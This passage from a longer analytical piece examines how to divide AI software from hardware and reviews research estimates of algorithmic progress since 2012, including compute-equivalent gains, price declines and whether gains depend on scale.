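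In a follow-up a few weeks later, Manheim credited a reader who had written that an AI system is software in something like the way a human being is chemistry. The description is true but rarely helps to explain what either of them does, and Manheim agreed that in this sense he had been wrong. He still claims that people will misunderstand AI systems if they expect to test and repair them like ordinary programs. That seems right, but it concerns how to think about a model, not whether someone can change it on a fixed stock of chips.

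UK patent law excludes computer programs "as such", so British judges have had to decide whether a neural network is a program. In February 2026 the UK Supreme Court held that it is, in *Emotional Perception AI Limited v Comptroller General of Patents* (2026). According to SCC Online's *Inside Landmark UK Supreme Court Ruling*, the company had argued that a network built as a physical machine is not a computer, and that even a network on a conventional computer contains no program, because of how its weights arise. The intellectual property firm Boult, in *A farewell to Aerotel and a welcome to the intermediate step*, quotes the Court's description of a network as "a set of instructions to manipulate data". A research summary from Nanyang Technological University (2025), published before the Supreme Court ruled, criticised a lower court's decision in the same case and maintained that weights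 are not programs in themselves. The ruling interprets a phrase in a patent statute, so it carries limited authority elsewhere, but it shows that something can be a program without a human author.

The third fact, the compute, raises a different difficulty. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and much of the work goes into producing one file. Like the sorted telephone directory, the file takes little work to copy and use only because somebody has already done the work of producing it.

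Suppose two developers start with equally good models. The first finds a better algorithm and trains a new model with the same amount of compute as before. The second keeps the old algorithm and uses a hundred times as much compute. Both produce a better file of weights, which a customer could fairly call better software, but the customer can't tell from the file which developer improved the algorithm. Anyone who wants to know what better methods can do alone has to separate the two cases by looking at how the weights were produced as well as at the weights themselves.

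### A model etched into a chip

Whether better weights require new hardware depends on where the weights are stored. Suppose one chip has a particular model's weights built into its circuits and can run only that model, while an ordinary GPU holds the same weights in memory. Apart from rounding, the two give the same answers. If the developer then trains the model further and gets better weights, the GPU's owner can load a new file, but the other owner must buy a new chip. If chip production had already stopped, only the GPU's owner could run the improved model.

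Engineers are already working on chips of this kind. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) proposes "One Model, One Chip", like the game cartridges of the 1980s and 1990s. It argues that chips must be programmable for training, but that this flexibility is wasteful when the model is only answering questions. A circuit that always multiplies by the same number can be simpler than one that must handle any number, and the design needs 4.85 times less silicon for each unit that multiplies and adds.

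Large language models are difficult to wire directly into silicon because of their size. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) estimates what this would take for GPT-OSS 120B, a language model whose weights OpenAI published. The chips would need about 176,000 square millimetres of silicon and more than 200 sets of photomasks, the templates that factories use to print circuits. The researchers propose a layout that would need far fewer masks, but they note that developers replace their models quickly, which makes a permanent chip a risky purchase.

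Some designs fall between the two machines. *BitROM* (2025) describes read-only chips whose weights are fixed during fabrication, and cites hybrid designs that add a small set of rewritable weights, called an *adapter*, to adjust the model for a new task. Only part of the network in such a hybrid can be changed. *Stateless Stochastic Computing for Generative AI on Superconducting Logic* (2026) compares hard-wired weights with programmable ones for one experimental kind of circuit. The programmable version can run any model with the same architecture, meaning the same arrangement of units and connections, but it needs 6.8 to 11 times as much logic, not counting the storage for the weights.

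Etching the weights makes them harder to update, but it doesn't change their values or the compute used to find them. Someone who cares about what can improve on existing machines will therefore count etched weights as hardware and loaded weights as software. The distinction won't matter to someone who cares about where improvement comes from.

### A device that cannot pass on what it learned

In the second thought experiment, an analogue device learns a task by adjusting its own components. Like Hinton's mortal computers, it cannot pass its settings to a second device, which would have to learn the task for itself.

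Being analogue does not by itself make the device uncopyable. *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* (2026) describes an analogue design that stores weights as levels of electrical conductance. The operator writes the weights once, when loading the model, and they stay there without power. The operator can keep the original file and load it into another chip. In the thought experiment no such file exists, because the device found its settings by learning on its own materials.

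In *The hardware is the software*, a 2023 opinion paper for a neuroscience journal, the engineering physicists Laydevant, Wright and colleagues argue that the human brain and body are not hardware that runs software either. They imagine the Lasans, deep-sea creatures on another planet who evolved to produce and detect laser light. Light can carry information over long distances using little energy, whereas communication in the human brain uses about 35 times as much energy as computation. The Lasans' brains would therefore be built differently from ours, and their thoughts would be structured differently as a result.

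Laydevant and colleagues also draw on the history of AI. The chess computer Deep Blue won with an algorithm that suited its special-purpose chips, and deep neural networks spread after 2012 partly because GPUs happened to be very good at multiplying large tables of numbers. They conclude that a physical system performs worse when forced to do something it isn't naturally suited to, which is a reason to build devices like the one in the thought experiment. Their examples show that hardware influences which algorithms succeed, but are weaker evidence that algorithms and hardware are inseparable in digital computers, where people routinely move the same network from one type of chip to another.

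The second thought experiment affects the question of danger mainly through scale. If a digital model acquires a dangerous ability, its owner can run copies on every suitable machine available, whereas the analogue device's ability stays in that one device until somebody trains another. Yet the device improved without anyone manufacturing new hardware, which is what people usually mean by a software improvement.

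### Three places to draw the line

These cases suggest several ways to separate software from hardware, each useful for a different purpose. None has an established name, so the labels are only for convenience.

On the *fixed-chips reading*, hardware is the equipment that exists on a given date, and software is everything that people or programs can change on it without manufacture. Loaded weights and the settings of the analogue device are software, while etched weights are hardware. This reading fits the question of what could happen if chip production stopped, but it oddly counts gains from longer training as software progress. Suppose a company trains a model for three months, and then uses the same algorithm on the same chips to train a larger one for two years. The second model will probably be better, and all of the improvement counts as software progress.

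On the *methods reading*, only algorithms are software. Trained weights are a product of the compute spent on them, whether they are stored in a file or etched into silicon. This is the natural reading for measuring algorithmic progress as a compute-equivalent gain. In the example of the two developers, only the first made software progress. Oddly, someone who downloads a model and runs it on an old computer gains new abilities from a file, but on this reading acquires no new software beyond the program that runs it.

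On the *design reading*, chip designs are software too, and only manufacture and finished equipment are hardware. Prytkova and Vannuccini's point about shared difficulty supports this reading, because if engineers can put the same improvement into either the code or the circuit, it seems arbitrary to count it as software only when it is in the code. For the etched model, the layout file is software and the chip is hardware. But on this reading, completing the design of a chip ten times faster than any in existence would already be a large advance in software, even though every existing computer would work exactly as before.

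### Growiec's framework and the physical-action reading

The economist Jakub Growiec divides hardware from software in a way that applies to people as well as computers. He proposed the idea in *The Hardware-Software Model* (2019) and developed it with Julia Jabłońska and Aleksandra Parteka in a 2024 working paper, *Hardware and Software*, which is unrelated to the reference article of the same name. They begin from the claim that all production needs physical action, which uses energy, and instructions that start and direct the action, which are information. They call the first hardware, or "brawn", and the second software, or "brains". Their production function, a formula for how much an economy produces from its inputs, is

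Output = *F*(*X*, *S*) = *F*(*L* + *K*, *H* + Ψ)

Hardware, *X*, is the sum of human physical labour *L* and physical capital *K*, which includes both ordinary machines and computers. Software, *S*, is the sum of human cognitive work *H* and digital software Ψ. Machines can therefore replace physical labour, and programs can replace cognitive work, at least within a single task. But hardware and software cannot fully replace each other, and output is zero if either is zero.

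Digital software has a formula of its own:

Ψ = *A* × *ψ* × *χK*

*A* is the stock of technological knowledge, *ψ* is how well programs can use it, and *χ* is the share of physical capital, *K*, that consists of compute, so *χK* is the stock of compute. Because copying a program costs almost nothing, the economists assume that software spreads to all the compute available. If the number of chips doubles, digital software doubles too, even if nobody writes any code. If the number of chips is fixed, digital software can grow only if *A* or *ψ* rises, and *ψ* has an upper limit because no program can outperform the best possible one.

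If *X* stays the same while *S* grows without limit, output rises towards a finite ceiling. The ceiling's height depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can replace another. In slides for the talk *Hardware, Software, and the Future of Economic Growth*, Growiec (2025) used a value of 0.83 for hardware and software, with the formula's parameters chosen to roughly match US growth and wages between 1968 and 2019. With those parameters, the ceiling is about 60 times the starting output (0.44, the share parameter for hardware, to the power of −5). That figure applies a formula fitted to five decades of ordinary growth to an extreme case, and it measures economic output, which may be a poor guide to how much damage an AI system could do.

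On the *physical-action reading*, hardware is whatever acts physically, including human bodies, and software is whatever supplies instructions, including human thought. If a person mixes chemicals by following an AI system's directions, the directions are software and the person's hands are hardware. Growiec and his co-authors acknowledge that the human body does "double duty", because it contains a brain as well as muscles. The analogue device also combines hardware and software. Growiec's blog post *The Hardware-Software Framework* described software as "disembodied". A reader objected that software always has some physical form, and that what matters is whether a different form could produce the same result. The device's learned behaviour fails that test, although it still directs what the device does.

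The economists hold that physical work can vary in amount but not in quality, so they count a faster chip as more hardware. Oddly, on this reading, they count the gain from a more precise tool as an improvement in software if the tool lets a worker direct the same effort more accurately, even though the tool had to be manufactured.

The four readings place the parts of an AI system as follows.

| Part | Fixed-chips | Methods | Design | Physical-action |
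|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training algorithm | Software | Software | Software | Software |
| Training data | Software | Not software | Software | Left out of Growiec's formula, which assumes that data is plentiful |
| Weights in a file | Software | Product of compute | Software | Software |
| Weights etched into a chip | Hardware | Product of compute | Hardware, but the layout file is software | Both |
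| Learned settings that nobody can copy | Software | Product of compute | Software | Both |
| Code for one type of chip | Software | Software | Software | Software |
| Design of a chip not yet made | A step towards new hardware | A step towards new hardware | Software | Software |
| Chips, cables and the finished data centre | Hardware | Hardware | Hardware | Hardware |

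## How much algorithms have improved since 2012

All four ways of drawing the line between hardware and software count a better training algorithm as software. The record of such improvements is therefore the best evidence of what software has achieved so far, but it is hard to interpret because developers adopted better algorithms and bought more chips during the same years. Researchers separate the two effects by comparing how much compute each algorithm needs to reach the same level of performance.

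### Counting a better method as extra compute

Suppose an old training method needs 10²² FLOP to reach a certain score on a test, and a new method reaches the same score with 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. Dividing 10²² by 2.5 × 10²¹ gives a compute-equivalent gain of 4.

Researchers often convert such a gain into a rate. A gain of 4 means the compute required has halved twice. If the new method appeared 16 months after the old one, the requirement halved every 8 months on average, or fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year.

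*Effective compute* is physical compute multiplied by this gain. A developer who uses 10²² FLOP with the new method has 4 × 10²² FLOP of effective compute relative to the old method. If the developer then uses three times as many FLOP, effective compute rises to 12 × 10²² FLOP.

The size of a compute-equivalent gain depends on the test and the score used to measure it, just as the gain from searching a telephone directory by repeated halving depends on how many names it holds. It also depends on whether one counts the compute used to train a model or to run it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) defines algorithmic efficiency by the compute needed for either one at a given level of performance, and the two can fall at different speeds.

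Computer scientists made similar comparisons before anyone applied them to neural networks. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes an unusually direct one from 2020, which tested programs that search for a way to satisfy a long list of logical conditions at once. The researchers ran programs from 2019 on computers from around 1999, and programs from the early 2000s on computers from 2019. Both combinations solved a similar number of problems, so twenty years of better programs had helped about as much as twenty years of better machines. A survey of more than 100 families of algorithms found less even progress. Between 30% and 43% had outpaced hardware on problems of moderate size, while many had stagnated.

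### Image recognition, 2012 to 2019

AlexNet, a 2012 neural network that labels photographs, set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) examined how much less compute later networks needed to match AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of the photographs.

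The two researchers, who worked at OpenAI, trained mostly public versions of networks that others had published up to 2019. For each network, they calculated the total FLOP needed to reach the target by multiplying the FLOP per picture, the number of pictures in the collection and the number of passes through the collection. The best, EfficientNet-b0, needed 22 times fewer passes than AlexNet and half as many FLOP per pass, so the total fell 44-fold over seven years, halving every 16 months. Over the same period, Moore's Law would have made hardware about 11 times more efficient.

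The measured 44-fold gain depends on choices that could reasonably have been different. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. If its makers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also changed how quickly the later networks' training steps shrank, which often made those networks look two to four times more efficient but hardly changed their final accuracy.

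They also estimated that effective compute for the largest AI experiments grew 7.5-million-fold between 2012 and 2018. Physical compute grew about 300,000-fold, so better algorithms contributed a further factor of 25.

In 2022 Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu measured progress in image recognition by fitting a statistical formula to published results, rather than by retraining old networks. The formula related a network's performance to its compute, data and date. According to Ho and colleagues, they found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every nine months. The 95% confidence interval was 4 to 25 months, according to Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). Algorithms explained between 25% and 70% of the improvement in performance, and compute between 30% and 55%.

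### Language models to 2023

Ho and colleagues, most of them at Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, applied the same approach to language models. They measured performance by *loss*, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the word that actually comes next in a text. Their starting point was a *scaling law*, a formula that predicts loss from the size of a model and the amount of text in its training:

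Loss = *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β

*N* is the number of weights, *D* is the amount of text, and the other letters are constants. The original law has an extra term for error that no model can remove, but the researchers' data could not determine its value, and they usually left it out.

They then assumed that better methods act like extra weights and extra text. A 2020 model with a billion weights might predict as well as a 2016 model with several billion. They let this "effective" size and text each grow by a constant percentage every year and looked for the growth rates that best matched the results. Because training compute is roughly proportional to *N* multiplied by *D*, the two rates combine into one. If effective size doubled every 24 months and effective text every 12, effective compute would double every 8 months.

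The sample came from more than 400 language models with scores on texts from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank, about 231 of which had enough information to use. In the preferred version of the formula, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Pooling the ten versions that predicted best gave 7.8 months, with a wider interval.

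From these rates, Ho and colleagues calculated that better algorithms did as much between 2014 and 2023 as a roughly 22,000-fold increase in compute would have done. This is the paper's best-known result, but it deserves the least confidence. No pair of models in the data shows even a 10,000-fold gain. The estimate comes from compounding an uncertain rate over about nine years, which greatly magnifies the uncertainty. A halving time of 7.5 months gives a gain of about 22,000-fold, while 8.4 months gives about 7,400-fold. The ends of the confidence interval give gains of about 190-fold and 17 million-fold.

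Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, so effective compute grew about 22-billion-fold. Physical compute accounted for a little under two-thirds of that growth, counted in doublings. Ho and colleagues also estimated each factor's contribution using *Shapley values*, which average the improvement from each factor over every order in which the factors could be added. By this measure, bigger models and more data account for 60% to 95% of the improvement in loss and algorithms for the other 5% to 40%. Algorithms contributed a lot by either measure, but most of the improvement came with more compute.

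Nearly all large language models now use the *transformer*, a network design from 2017. Earlier designs would need about 7 times as much compute to match its performance, with an interval of 3 to 46 times.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Tests of next-word prediction no longer measure progress in language models well. Ho and colleagues also deliberately left out improvements made after the main training run, which account for much of the recent progress. Newer estimates therefore use benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks.

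Individual benchmarks are hard to use for measuring long trends, because old ones become too easy to distinguish between good models and new ones are too hard for older models to score at all. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by combining 38 benchmarks into a single scale. Many models had taken several of the tests, so the overlaps show how hard each test is compared with the others, much as chess players who have never met can be ranked through shared opponents. The paper uses 1,324 scores to estimate one capability number for each of 179 models.

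They then needed to know how much capability extra compute buys when the method stays the same. For this they used three families of LLaMA models, from the company Meta, because the models within a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. They wrote

*C* = *k* log(*F*) + *b*

where *C* is capability, *F* is training compute and *k* is the capability that compute buys. The remaining term, *b*, measures the quality of the method. Among the most capable models *b* rose by 0.297 a year, and the average *k* was 0.168. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of *e* to the power 0.297/0.168, or about 6.

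The range runs from 1 to 50, so algorithms might have hardly improved or improved enormously. Most of the uncertainty lies in *k*. The LLaMA 2 family implies a factor of about 4 a year, and LLaMA 3.1 about 20. Extra compute seems to have raised capability less in the LLaMA 3.1 family, which leaves more of the general progress to attribute to better methods. The researchers could not explain the difference and were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure. When they looked only at the models with the best methods for their date, even if those models were not the most capable, the central estimate rose to 9, with a range from 3 to 40.

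*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues at MIT FutureTech, 2025) examines the cost of using a model after training. It uses the lowest advertised prices for many models between April 2024 and November 2025. Providers charge by the *token*, a word or piece of a word, so multiplying the price by the number of tokens a model used on a benchmark gives the cost of the whole test. The benchmarks covered graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics and repairs to real software.

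Among the models that offered the best value, the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Not all of that came from better algorithms. To isolate the algorithms' contribution, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, whose prices should stay close to cost because anyone with suitable chips can run them and compete. They divided the fall in price by the fall in hardware prices, which left a factor of about 3 a year. The evidence from the software-repair benchmark is thin, with only 21 price points, and the estimate of 3 excludes it because nearly all the models tested on it had closed weights.

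Tadepalli, a researcher at the policy institute GovAI, combined four estimates into one to gauge how quickly a fixed stock of chips could become able to do more research. He gave half the weight to the FutureTech figure for science questions, because it concerns inference, and split the rest equally among three estimates based on training. His central estimate is a factor of about 2.5 a year, with a range of about 1.5 to 7.5.

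The table shows each main estimate as a yearly factor. The ranges in brackets are the researchers' own, converted in the same way.

| Source | Performance held constant | What fell | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy, 2012–2019 | FLOP to train | 1.7 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Accuracy in image recognition | Compute to train | 2.5 (1.4 to 8) |
| Ho and colleagues | Loss on standard texts, 2012–2023 | Compute to train | 2.7 (1.8 to 6.3) |
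| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Combined score on 38 benchmarks | Compute to train | 6 (1 to 50) |
| Gundlach and colleagues, all causes | Score on one benchmark, 2024–2025 | Price to run | 5 to 10 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, algorithms only | Score on one benchmark, 2024–2025 | Price to run, adjusted for hardware | About 3 |

### Why the estimates disagree

Some published figures are far higher than any in the table, mostly because researchers counted different things. Tadepalli cites an Epoch AI analysis that found the price of a fixed capability falling 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. Mistaking the 900-fold figure for the speed of algorithmic progress would lead a reader to expect a fixed stock of chips to become vastly more capable within months.

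Developers can use more compute in training to reduce the compute needed for inference. They can do this by training a small model for longer than usual or by distilling it from a larger one. Tadepalli cites an estimate that cutting inference compute by a factor of ten takes ten to a hundred times more training compute. Part of the fall in inference prices may therefore come from extra compute used in training, and if the stock of chips were fixed, that compute would still have to come from it.

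Prices also depend on things other than the amount of calculation. Hernandez and Brown describe a contest to train an image classifier as cheaply as possible. The winning cost fell from $2,323 to $12.60 in less than a year, a factor of 184, but the FLOP needed to reach the same accuracy fell only tenfold. The rest came from better chips, cheaper cloud computing and programs that used the chips more fully. A price can also fall because a company accepts a smaller profit, and Gundlach and colleagues suspect that competition caused one sudden drop in their data.

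FLOP counts can err in the opposite direction, understating how much software could do with existing chips. If programmers rewrite code so that a chip sits idle less often, each training run uses the same number of FLOP but finishes sooner, so the owner can do more runs. Studies that count FLOP leave out this gain.

Token prices can understate or overstate progress. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) compares GPT-3 in 2020, at $60 per million input tokens, with a budget OpenAI model in 2026, at $1. The price only about halved each year, but this understates progress because the newer model is also much better. Falling prices can also overstate progress, because newer models often use many more tokens to reach an answer. Token prices are therefore a poor measure unless the comparison also fixes what the tokens achieve.

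The largest differences come from whether the goal is to match an old result or reach a new one. Someone matching a result knows that it is possible, and may be able to train on the outputs of a model that already achieved it. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of scores in the highest range on the science questions fell 31-fold a year, while the price of scores in the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold. They suggest that this kind of training, called distillation, may be part of the reason. Meanwhile, the cost of running the most capable models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because those models were bigger and reasoned for longer.

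If a catastrophe needed only abilities that some model already has, the compute required for them would fall at the fast, catching-up rate. Abilities beyond any existing model would depend on the slower rate at the frontier. That rate is harder to measure because nobody ran the old method at the scale needed to match the new result, which would have cost too much. Researchers have to extend a scaling law to guess how much compute the old method would have needed. The Rosetta Stone study tried to get closer to the frontier rate by leaving out distilled models, whose training compute does not include the compute used to train the teacher model.

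### Objections to a single number

Effective compute treats every improvement in method as if it were extra chips, so a model of the economy can represent both with one quantity. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's simulation of how AI might affect the economy, uses effective compute in this way and lists the limitations. The measure reduces algorithmic progress to a single dimension and does not show how an improvement may vary with the scale of compute. GATE also leaves out the availability and quality of data.

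The most damaging objection is about scale, because an improvement may help a great deal in a large training run and not at all in a small one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments that retrained older network designs with and without certain innovations. At the performance of a transformer trained with 10¹⁵ FLOP, all the innovations together gave about an 8-fold gain over older designs. Ho and colleagues took 10²⁵ FLOP, ten billion times more compute, as the frontier. According to Tadepalli, the total gain was 6,930-fold when extended to that scale. A single figure for "algorithmic progress since 2012" should therefore come with the scale it applies to. Whether the gains depended on the growth of compute is a separate question, and an important one for a world without new chips.

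The Rosetta Stone formula assumes that algorithmic progress does not depend on scale, because *k* stays constant and only *b* improves. Its researchers acknowledged that compute requirements might be falling faster at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²¹, but they did not have enough data to check. The formula in Ho and colleagues' 2024 study of language models makes a similar assumption. They also tried versions that let the effect of scale change over time, and those predicted nearly as well as the preferred one, so their data cannot rule out scale-dependence.

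Progress also varies by task. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, collected results for thousands of open-weight models and estimated the best score that developers could expect at each level of training compute. They fitted these estimates to models from one period and checked them against models from the next. The best expected score for a given amount of compute hardly changed on four of six benchmarks, including graduate-level science questions, but it kept rising in competition mathematics.

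This is weak evidence that methods had stopped improving outside mathematics, because each period after the first lasted only about three months. At the rate Ho and colleagues found, three months of algorithmic progress is equivalent to about 28% more compute, which could easily go unnoticed in data that cover several powers of ten. The contrast with mathematics is more convincing, because the same test did detect improvement there. It suggests that better training after the main run helped some skills much more than others, so no single multiplier could describe progress in both mathematics and other skills.

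The estimate by Ho and colleagues also includes any gains from better training data. A model trained on better-chosen text reaches the same loss with less compute, and they could not separate this effect from that of a better algorithm. On the methods reading, which does not treat training data as software, some of the measured progress should not count.

None of these objections undermines the direct comparisons. Training EfficientNet-b0 to AlexNet's accuracy takes far fewer FLOP than training AlexNet did, whether the factor is 30 or 44. Several estimates of yearly improvement, from image recognition, text prediction and inference prices, also fall between 2.5 and 3 times. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the studies measured different things over different periods, and their ranges are wide enough that it could be partly luck.

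The rates are most trustworthy for short periods and for amounts of compute close to those that developers already use. Ho and colleagues say their work contains no compelling evidence that the methods of 2023 would let someone match a large model with a tiny fraction of its compute. On a fixed stock of chips, two more years of progress at a factor of 2.5 to 3 a year would multiply effective compute by 6 to 9. If physical training compute had also kept doubling about every six months, as it did historically, more hardware would have added another factor of 16. The estimate of 6 to 9 assumes that researchers would keep finding improvements as quickly as they did when their supply of chips was growing.

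## Whether past gains needed more hardware

Those yearly rates of progress come from a period when compute was growing quickly. Researchers have had to estimate what better methods would have achieved if the chips had stayed the same. Some train old and new designs at several sizes to see whether the newer design's lead depends on size. Others use data on released models to estimate how much of the improvement compute can explain. Most of this evidence suggests that algorithms would have achieved less on a fixed stock of chips than the yearly rates imply, but the progress of small models is evidence against this.

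### A lead that grows with compute

Before the transformer, many leading language models were *long short-term memory* networks, or LSTMs, which read a text one token at a time and carry forward a running memory of it. A transformer compares all the tokens at once, so chips can process many of them in parallel, but these comparisons take a lot of compute. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues argue in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) that this overhead makes transformers impractical at low compute and that their advantage appears only in larger models.

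*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* describes a direct test. Researchers at MIT trained LSTMs with about 1.6 million to 20.5 million weights and transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million, all on the same collection of web text. For each design they fitted the formula

Loss − 1.9 = *A* / *C*^α

where *C* is training compute, *A* is a constant and 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model can remove. A larger α means that extra compute helps more. It came out at 0.093 for transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs.

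That small difference has a large effect on compute. With these values, halving the removable part of the loss takes roughly 1,700 times as much compute for a transformer and 30,000 times as much for an LSTM. The LSTM therefore falls further behind as the target loss gets lower. It needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to bring the removable loss down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to bring it down to 2.5. Extending both curves to the compute budgets of 2017 gives a factor of about 77.

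An improvement is *scale-dependent* when its advantage over the old method changes with the amount of compute. Such a method can be useful even if compute stops growing.

If chip production had stopped in 2017, developers could still have switched from LSTMs to transformers and gained roughly a factor of 77. But they would have missed the additional advantage that came with later, larger training runs.

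### What the smaller changes added

The MIT researchers also tested how much refinements to the transformer since 2017 had contributed. They used *ablations*, experiments that remove or reverse one component to see how much worse the model becomes. They measured how much more compute each altered version of a model with 3.6 million weights needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

Most of the changes helped only a little. The largest gain, 1.87-fold, came from rescaling signals at an earlier point inside the network. A better optimizer, the rule that turns a model's mistakes into changes to its weights, gave 1.67-fold. A newer way of encoding word order gave 1.44-fold, and a newer formula for the network's units gave 1.17-fold. Different schedules for shrinking the training steps made less than a 5% difference.

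Multiplying the separate estimates of these gains, including the step from LSTM to early transformer, gives a predicted combined gain of 21.7-fold, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. (This is the same 7.9 as before, because a loss of 5.3 is 3.4 above the floor of 1.9.) For the changes made after the first transformers, the predicted gain was 3.55-fold and the measured gain was 1.33-fold. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, which would run worse than the original Model T because the other parts no longer suit the engine. The test would therefore exaggerate how much engines alone had improved.

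The refinements also helped by about the same factor at every size tested. The researchers did not test three other improvements: better training data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and *mixture of experts*, a design in which only a few of a model's many sub-networks work on each token. Including rough published figures for these brings the total gain at this small scale to about 76-fold, far below the 22,000-fold estimate for 2012 to 2023.

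The researchers close most of the gap with two changes whose effects depend on scale. One is the move from LSTMs to transformers, which they estimate gave a 352-fold gain at a training budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for 2023. The other is a correction to how developers divided compute between a larger model and more training text. Under an influential 2020 recipe, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model about 5.4 times larger and use about 1.9 times as much text. A 2022 study showed that the two should grow at about the same rate. Correcting this gives a 3.7-fold gain at the 2023 budget. The researchers calculated that figure from published formulas without training any models, and they do not know which recipe many developers followed.

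The refinements and mixture of experts raise the gain another 2.6-fold, to a total of about 3,360-fold. The two scale-dependent changes account for a little over 10 of the nearly 12 doublings in that total, or 88%. The 6,930-fold figure that Tadepalli used comes from an earlier version of the study.

The 88% is an extrapolation. The fitted curves start at 10¹⁶ FLOP, and the 2023 budget is more than a million times larger, far beyond what anyone has used to train an LSTM. When the researchers made the difference between the two values of α a quarter larger or smaller, while keeping the measured result at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two changes still made up most of the total. The comparison may also be biased against LSTMs, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale up transformers and little time on LSTMs. Better methods for scaling LSTMs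 might narrow the gap. The widening from 7.9-fold to 29-fold was measured, so it deserves much more confidence than any figure in the hundreds or thousands.

### The choice of baseline

Because of scale dependence, the yearly rate of progress also depends on the baseline. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives the example of a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that use the same method but are trained with increasing amounts of compute. Their efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs. They are always about twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so the growth rate against that baseline is zero.

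A clerk who searches a telephone directory by repeatedly halving it would show the same effect. If the directory grew from 1,000 names to a million, his advantage over someone reading from the first page would grow 500-fold, even though his method had not changed. Likewise, the 63% comes entirely from larger training runs and would disappear if compute stopped growing.

Some of the progress measured since 2012 probably needed more hardware. The researchers estimate that, at 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold between 2012 and 2023. The compute needed for a given result would then have halved about every two and a half years, compared with every 8.4 months in the best-known estimate for language models. But 10¹⁶ FLOP is a tiny amount of compute, so the 20-fold estimate is a poor guide to what developers could have done with the larger stocks of chips they owned by 2023.

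### Methods that help at any size

Sanderson and colleagues looked for methods that would still help if compute stopped growing. They call an advance *compute-independent* if it gives similar gains at low and high compute, and *compute-dependent* if it gives small gains, or losses, at low compute and large gains at high compute. The terms describe how much compute a method needs in order to help, so researchers may still discover a compute-dependent method in small experiments.

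They trained two versions of a small language model, with about 50 million and 110 million weights, and changed one or more components at a time. The table gives the compute-equivalent gain for each change. A figure below 1 means the altered model needed more compute than the unaltered one.

| Change | Gain with 50 million weights | Gain with 110 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation, which rescales signals inside the network | 1.84 | 1.42 |
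| Rotary embeddings, which encode word order | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention, which suits the calculation to the chip's memory | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention, which saves memory by sharing part of the calculation | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention, which compares each token with only some of the others | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Gains of up to 3.5-fold support the claim that better methods can help without more compute. But the combined gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, even though these methods are supposed to help equally at every scale. All of these runs also stopped after 50,000 training steps, while the full-size model would need about 600,000 to finish learning. The two compute-dependent methods nearly matched the baseline on the larger model but never beat it, so the evidence that they help at greater scale comes from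 other published work. Those figures vary. Sanderson and colleagues report a 7-fold to 11-fold gain from mixture of experts, while the MIT group puts it at 2-fold at most.

FlashAttention also gave a gain that FLOP counts miss, because it cut the training time of the larger model from 484 minutes to 320.

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that if compute had stopped growing, language models could still have improved through methods of this kind. That is plausible for a while, but a developer can adopt each method only once. Many current models already use rotary embeddings and FlashAttention, so if compute stopped growing today, further gains would require new methods.

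### Evidence from released models

Small experiments can hold everything except the method constant, but they may not reflect what happens in the largest training runs. Data on released models cover those runs, but developers choose how much compute each one uses.

The 2024 study of language models that produced the 8.4-month figure assumed that all developers had equally good methods in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, explains how this assumption can bias the estimate. Some developers have better methods than others, and this may affect how much data and compute they use. A company with good methods might release the best model without a huge training run, or it might also have the largest datasets. If better methods go with smaller runs, a statistical analysis will underestimate the contribution of scale and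 overestimate progress in methods. If they go with larger runs, it will do the opposite.

Whitfill's evidence that the rate of progress was overestimated is a discrepancy between two measurements of the exponent in the formula relating loss to the amount of training text. Experiments that hold the method fixed put the exponent at about 0.37, while the 2024 study estimated about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress has this exponent in its denominator, so an exponent nine times too small would make the rate about nine times too high. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate and notes that the two figures could differ for many other reasons. The 2024 study attributed the difference to the sizes of the models in its data.

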